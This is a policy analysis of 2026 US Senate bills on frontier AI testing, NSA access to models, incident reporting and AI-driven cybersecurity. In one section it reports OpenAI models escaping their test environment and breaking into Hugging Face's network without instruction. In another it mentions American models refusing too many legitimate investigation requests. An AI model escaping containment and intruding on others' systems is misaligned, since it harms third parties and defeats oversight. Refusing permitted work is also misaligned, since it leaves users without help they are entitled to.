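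To confirm Warner's explanation for any one outage, an incident report would have to show that a security patch broke the system, that AI had found the flaw, and that staff cut corners because they were rushed. By late November, the NSA's outage came closest to meeting that standard, and the public evidence for the others was much weaker. Warner's account is a reasonable hypothesis about why outages might become more common, but he was too quick to apply it to all of that week's outages. He said "the evidence so far" pointed toward "legitimate efforts to secure our systems," which is true of the NSA's outage but unsupported for the FAA's.

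On November 17, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said his agency had found no sign of malicious activity in the FAA's ground stop. He referred a question about the NSA to the Defense Department and did not offer a common cause. His main point was that systems should survive disruption whether it comes from an attack, a bad patch or "a modernization update gone awry," according to *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026). He thought talk of an AI "vulnpocalypse" had perhaps made people forget this. Andersen's advice has an advantage over Warner's diagnosis because people can act on it before settling the cause, since a working backup would have helped the FAA as much as the NSA.

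### How quickly attackers use what AI finds

The case for acting quickly depends on how fast attackers now move, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

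Finding a flaw in a program is different from exploiting it. A researcher may spot a mistake without knowing how to use it to break in, and many mistakes never give anyone a way in. Warner's November statement was about finding flaws, for which Epoch AI had weaker evidence. Its evidence was stronger for exploitation, the step Warner left unstated. That evidence also suggests that organizations should worry about flaws that are already public, because a published patch shows attackers what the maintainers changed, and a capable model can help turn that knowledge into an attack before everyone has installed the fix.

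AI found flaws in PHP, a language that about 70% of websites use, and word of them leaked before the maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The discovery disrupted services before any patch went wrong, because the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others judged it safer to temporarily limit access to their own sites.

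Mass exploitation had not followed by October 26. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The rush to patch may be why the attacks failed to spread. Five days is also a short time, and a careful spy would try not to be noticed. The episode supports Warner's claim that AI can force a great many organizations to patch at once, but it gives less support to the idea that attackers with AI will outpace defenders.

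On November 13, the FBI warned that criminals and government-aligned hackers had been using an AI tool called ARTEX since August to automate intrusions. Gatz reported that some had gained privileged access, meaning control that ordinary users do not have, in under three hours. But officials told the House committee on November 18 that they saw no sign of adversaries taking advantage of the time organizations needed to patch. This evidence supports Warner's claim that AI automates attacks. It gives less support to the claim that attackers were already exploiting the many newly found flaws, if that is what he means.

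Even so, slower patching is not a good remedy. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accepted that the faster pace could cause more outages but called it "vital" to the security of all IT infrastructure. An outage usually ends within hours or days, but an intruder may stay for months and steal records that nobody can get back.

### The Cantwell and Rounds letter

On the day of Warner's statement, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI. Their diagnosis was much the same. AI can find weaknesses and help attackers exploit them "faster than many organizations can respond," they wrote, and testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House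 to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, described what the senators wanted done about it:

- The task force would bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, NIST, CISA and other agencies.
- It would speed up work on AI tools that continuously look for vulnerabilities, write and test fixes, and block attacks before they spread.
- CISA would take charge of getting banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies to adopt the tools.
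- A "national cyber defense grand challenge" would show how far AI can cut the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting against it.
- The task force would set security standards for autonomous AI agents. Several banks have said they cannot tell whether an agent accessing account data is rogue or acting for a customer.

All three senators think AI has sped up discovery more than repair and want the federal government to do more, but they differ on where it should act first. Cantwell and Rounds concentrated on defenders and asked the executive branch for a program it could start without a new law. Warner used the outages to renew his push for legislation on AI safeguards and cybersecurity. On November 19 he also called for a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026) in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*.

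The letter fits Warner's diagnosis of the outages better than his own remedies do. If organizations break their systems because they cannot test patches quickly enough, a tool that tests patches addresses the problem directly. A safety test for a new AI model would not help a bank install patches. A duty to disclose could add to the pressure if it covered flaws that AI finds in other companies' software, because each disclosure would give both attackers and defenders something new to act on. Warner's approach does more to address attackers, since safeguards could delay their access to the most capable models.

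A defensive tool that writes and installs fixes automatically could spread a faulty fix as quickly as a good one, so the testing that Cantwell and Rounds asked for is essential. Old equipment also limits the defensive program. Software cannot give a decades-old telecommunications network the capacity to handle a surge in data, and replacing such equipment is slow and, as the FAA found, risky.

CISA may also be too weak to bring defensive AI to thousands of hospitals and utilities, as Cantwell and Rounds propose. Many of these organizations have few security staff of their own, and CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised in June to refill about 600 posts, and by September some 250 recruits were waiting for security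 clearances. When James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, raised the cuts at the House hearing in November, Mullin replied that new technology allowed the agency to meet its mission. He did not say which technology, and Congress would need to know that to assess the proposal.

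## Compulsory testing before release in the 2026 bills

On the day of his July speech, Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 5061. It keeps most of his 2024 bill, which gave duties only to federal agencies, and adds a requirement that companies give the NSA a working copy of any of the most capable models before releasing it. Two months later he and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a stricter bill with binding standards, but Congress has not passed either bill.

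Warner's main argument in the speech, which his office published, was that Congress had waited too long to write rules for social media, and that the worst national security failures often come when the government recognizes a threat but does not act until after a crisis. S. 5061 was one of six bills he introduced that day, and he had made AI a defining issue of his reelection campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

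### Which models the bill covers

S. 5061 counts a model as a frontier model if it "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" great skill at tasks that could seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A system that combines several models can also qualify.

The usual alternative is a threshold for the computing power used in training. Such a threshold can miss a small model that is very good at hacking, so Warner's definition is more closely tied to the danger. His definition is also harder to apply, because a company knows how much computing power it used but has to test a model to learn what the model can do. The company can only estimate what someone else could modify the model to do.

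An AI Risk Board inside NIST would develop the tests that determine which capabilities count. NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would need top secret clearances and could not vote on matters that directly benefit them or their employers. The board would also write best practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and the misuse of models by a company's own staff.

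The Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board, but the bill sets no deadline for the board's tests and no delay before the companies' duty begins. At first, companies might have to decide for themselves whether a model is covered. The tests may also be hard to write. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology objected that OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on evaluation and audit methods that do not yet exist. Warner's board would have to develop many of the same methods.

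In 2023 Warner complained that the Biden administration's voluntary commitments applied mostly to the most advanced products. His own compulsory rule has a similar limit, but it would also cover a less advanced model that someone could modify to do something dangerous enough.

### What the NSA would receive

A company would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center everything needed to run a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), at least 21 days before introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce. With the weights, the NSA could test the model on its own computers and try modifying it, which an ordinary customer account would not allow. But spies would also have a second place to steal the model from.

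Warner said the bill would establish "mandatory, secure testing." It would make access to models compulsory, but companies could choose whether to follow the guidance the NSA shared based on testing. If the agency found that a model could break into a common type of power plant controller, for example, the company could ignore the warning and release the model on schedule. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime."

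The checkpoint could still be useful, because it would give the people at risk some warning. The bill would revive the test-bed that Congress removed from Warner's 2024 proposal and open it to critical infrastructure operators and their software suppliers. A utility could run an unreleased model against a copy of its control system and start fixing any flaws the model found. It would have only three weeks, but that is better than learning about the flaws on release day.

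The bill authorizes no new money and directs the NSA to build the test-bed with resources from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

King & Spalding found four gaps in the access rule:

- A company would not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing before releasing its model.
- The bill does not specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days.
- It has no process for settling disagreements about test results.
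- It does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review of their own models.

The first two gaps limit how much the rule can delay a release, which probably makes the bill easier for companies to accept. The others are harder to defend, because a company could receive a warning based on secret evidence and have no formal way to answer it.

Companies would also have to list each frontier model in a NIST registry before release, and could contest the need to register.

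### The penalty

A company that failed to give the NSA access would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the agency's guidance. The fine applies only to the access rule, and the bill sets no amount for failing to register.

Before taking enforcement action, the attorney general would have to notify the company and give it seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access to it. The bill does not state whether a company that complies would still owe money for the days before the notice. If not, a company could sell a model for a month, comply when the notice arrives and pay nothing.

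Even the full $3 million is a small sum for a leading AI company. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a minimum of $1 million a day in his own testing bill, or at least $30 million over the same 30 days, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could have owed up to $50 million a day under the daily fines in Warner's 2021 breach-reporting bill. The new bill sets only a minimum, so a court might impose more, but a company in a hurry might accept the minimum fine as a business expense.

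### What the bill keeps and adds

S. 5061 keeps the 2024 bill's public database of AI incidents, the confidential and voluntary reports that feed it, the extension of the NVD and the CVE program to AI flaws, and the work on supply chains. It should also narrow the earlier bill's very broad definitions. An event would have to "materially" increase a risk to count as an incident, and NIST would publish examples of what that means.

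NIST would also have to identify what caused each incident it reviews, including any misuse. This would partly serve the purpose of the investigations that make aviation reports useful, though the bill creates no investigators.

The most important addition for ordinary cybersecurity would require NIST, within 180 days, to produce a plan to reform the NVD, including advice on which flaws to patch first, and to begin using AI to describe flaws. The 2024 bill was about recording flaws in AI systems, while the new one also covers the flaws that AI finds in other software, which are now much more numerous. The advice on patching fits Warner's later account of the November outages, because an organization that cannot install every patch at once needs to know which can wait. But the NVD already had a backlog, and a plan without money may not reduce it.

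Another addition deals with the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh whether to tell a software maker about a flaw an agency has discovered or keep it secret and use it for spying. The bill would give the agencies involved 90 days to report on whether this process works for flaws in AI systems and whether it would produce too many notices for companies to handle.

The director of national intelligence would separately report on whether rapid discovery by outside hackers changes the case for disclosing flaws. There is good reason to think it does, because keeping a flaw secret is most valuable when nobody else is likely to find it. If a foreign hacker with a capable model can find the same flaw within weeks, keeping it secret is less useful and leaves Americans exposed. The bill does not change the rules on disclosure.

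The bill would also have the NSA run a pilot program for at least three years to share intelligence with AI developers about foreign attempts to steal models, sabotage them or copy their abilities without permission. Only American companies that supply AI or related infrastructure to federal agencies could join.

Companies that share information under this part of the bill would be protected from lawsuits, but reports to the public incident database would still only be kept confidential. Warner has therefore fixed one of the main weaknesses of his 2024 reporting system, but only for intelligence about foreign threats, not for the ordinary failures that the database is meant to collect.

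### Would it have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to do so, according to a letter to the administration from Warner and four other Democratic senators (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

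S. 5061's access rule would probably not have applied. The 21 days count back from a model's commercial release, and companies usually run internal evaluations before then. If OpenAI had already released one of the models, it would have had to give the NSA access before that release, but evaluating the model later would not have created a new duty.

The intrusion fits the bill's definition of a safety incident fairly easily, because the operation of an AI system endangered another company's property. It is less clearly a security incident, because nobody outside OpenAI appears to have manipulated its models or extracted information about them. But Hugging Face stores other people's models, and the intrusion would also count as one if the intruder could copy or alter them.

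The label would not have changed OpenAI's duties, because reporting either kind of incident under S. 5061 is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal from Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would require companies to report critical safety incidents, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the proposal, notes that companies would have 72 hours to report and that three of the four kinds of critical incident require no actual harm. A rule like this is better suited to an accident inside a company because it does not depend on a sale.

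The models involved in the intrusion escaped during a test, so under Warner's plan the NSA would have to contain models that their own developer had failed to contain.

### The Warner and Schatz bill

Warner and Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 on September 24. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schatz promised "enforceable" safety and security standards, which S. 5061 lacks. The table compares S. 5061 with the September bill, whose terms are taken from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

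| | S. 5061 (July) | Warner and Schatz bill (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | At least 21 days | At least 45 days |
| Who gets access | The NSA | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Standards for developers | Best practices and voluntary guidance | Enforceable technical standards and security controls |
| Safety plans | Not required | Required |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat |

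In two months, Warner went from proposing compulsory access with voluntary guidance to proposing compulsory standards, plans and reports. The reporting duty might have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but the access rule would have had the same difficulty as the one in S. 5061 because it also depends on release.

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. He said it was "as pared down as possible." Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

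Cruz had a reasonable point about haste. Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator five days after introducing the bill, without a committee hearing on it. But Cruz said he shared concerns about AI safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

Some senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block a release goes further than anything in S. 5061. But the bipartisan talks had stalled by the day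 of Warner's request, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

### Voluntary review, an industry regulator or binding rules

The Trump administration prefers voluntary review. Executive Order 14409, issued in early June 2026, invites companies to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. One advantage is that the order did not have to wait for Congress. Officials can also adjust it as models change, and companies that volunteer have more reason to help the testers than companies only meeting a legal minimum. Voluntary review may also be less likely to slow American companies down. President Trump accepts that AI needs some regulation but does not want to lose the country's lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

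Voluntary testing is weak because a company can refuse, and the one that refuses may be the one that most needs checking. The administration has not relied entirely on voluntary cooperation. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after private negotiations.

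In their letter of August 4, Warner and his colleagues accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns. They objected that its standards were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable," and they asked for public criteria, notice to companies and a way to appeal. They concluded that the review of frontier models needs a basis in statute.

S. 5061 would not provide most of what the letter requested. Companies would know when to hand over a model, but the bill has no appeal process, no limits on the use of export controls and no criteria for restricting a model. The Commerce Department could still do to another company what it did to Anthropic, and might do it more often once the NSA had tested every frontier model.

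In the letter, the senators also made Warner's case on China, arguing that customers may choose a Chinese model if they cannot predict whether an American one will stay available. They pointed out that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, and that the company the OpenAI models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. The share price is weak evidence, since many things move a stock. The investigation is a better example, though it has more to do with how readily American models refuse requests than with federal review.

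In a September 15 interview, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner argued that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China. In March he had called a proposed pause on building data centers "idiocy" that would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). The positions are compatible, because a company could do much of its own final testing during the 21 days, whereas a pause on construction would last until Congress agreed on safeguards. But his critics are right that the burden would fall mainly on American companies, since a Chinese developer that posts a model online is unlikely to send the NSA a copy first.

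Leading AI companies have proposed an industry-run regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding noted reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the idea with the industry. Such a body could pay enough to hire people who understand the newest models, and could change its rules faster than Congress can change a law. FINRA can also punish its members, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version without similar legal backing would depend on the companies' willingness to accept its decisions.

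So far, companies have made only a joint commitment, which they and Trump signed on September 29. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and acknowledges that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time."

Supporters of binding government standards think the companies have too much to gain from moving fast. Schatz asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. He told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that AI agents were already escaping and causing harm. Binding standards would also protect careful companies from losing business to competitors that take fewer precautions. This view has some Republican support. Hawley called for compulsory testing on national security grounds the day Cruz objected. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut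 Democrat, were already pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for detailed standards, at least for now. The NSA can learn something from running a model even before anyone agrees on how to measure its dangers. If the government enforces a standard without a reliable measurement, it may penalize safe models or approve dangerous ones. The lack of reliable measurements is a reason to develop them quickly, but it also makes S. 5061's modest rule easier to put into practice than the September bill's broader ones.

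### Where the bills stand

According to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026), S. 5061 went to the Commerce Committee, where the 2024 bill died. S. 5061 had no co-sponsors when AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed it, whereas the 2024 bill had a Republican co-sponsor from the start.

Warner's bill with Schatz has not advanced since Cruz blocked it. Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI safety in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

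Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce them. Because Democrats won the Senate majority in the November 3 election, Cruz will lose the Commerce chairmanship in January, but he or any other senator could still block a request for unanimous consent.
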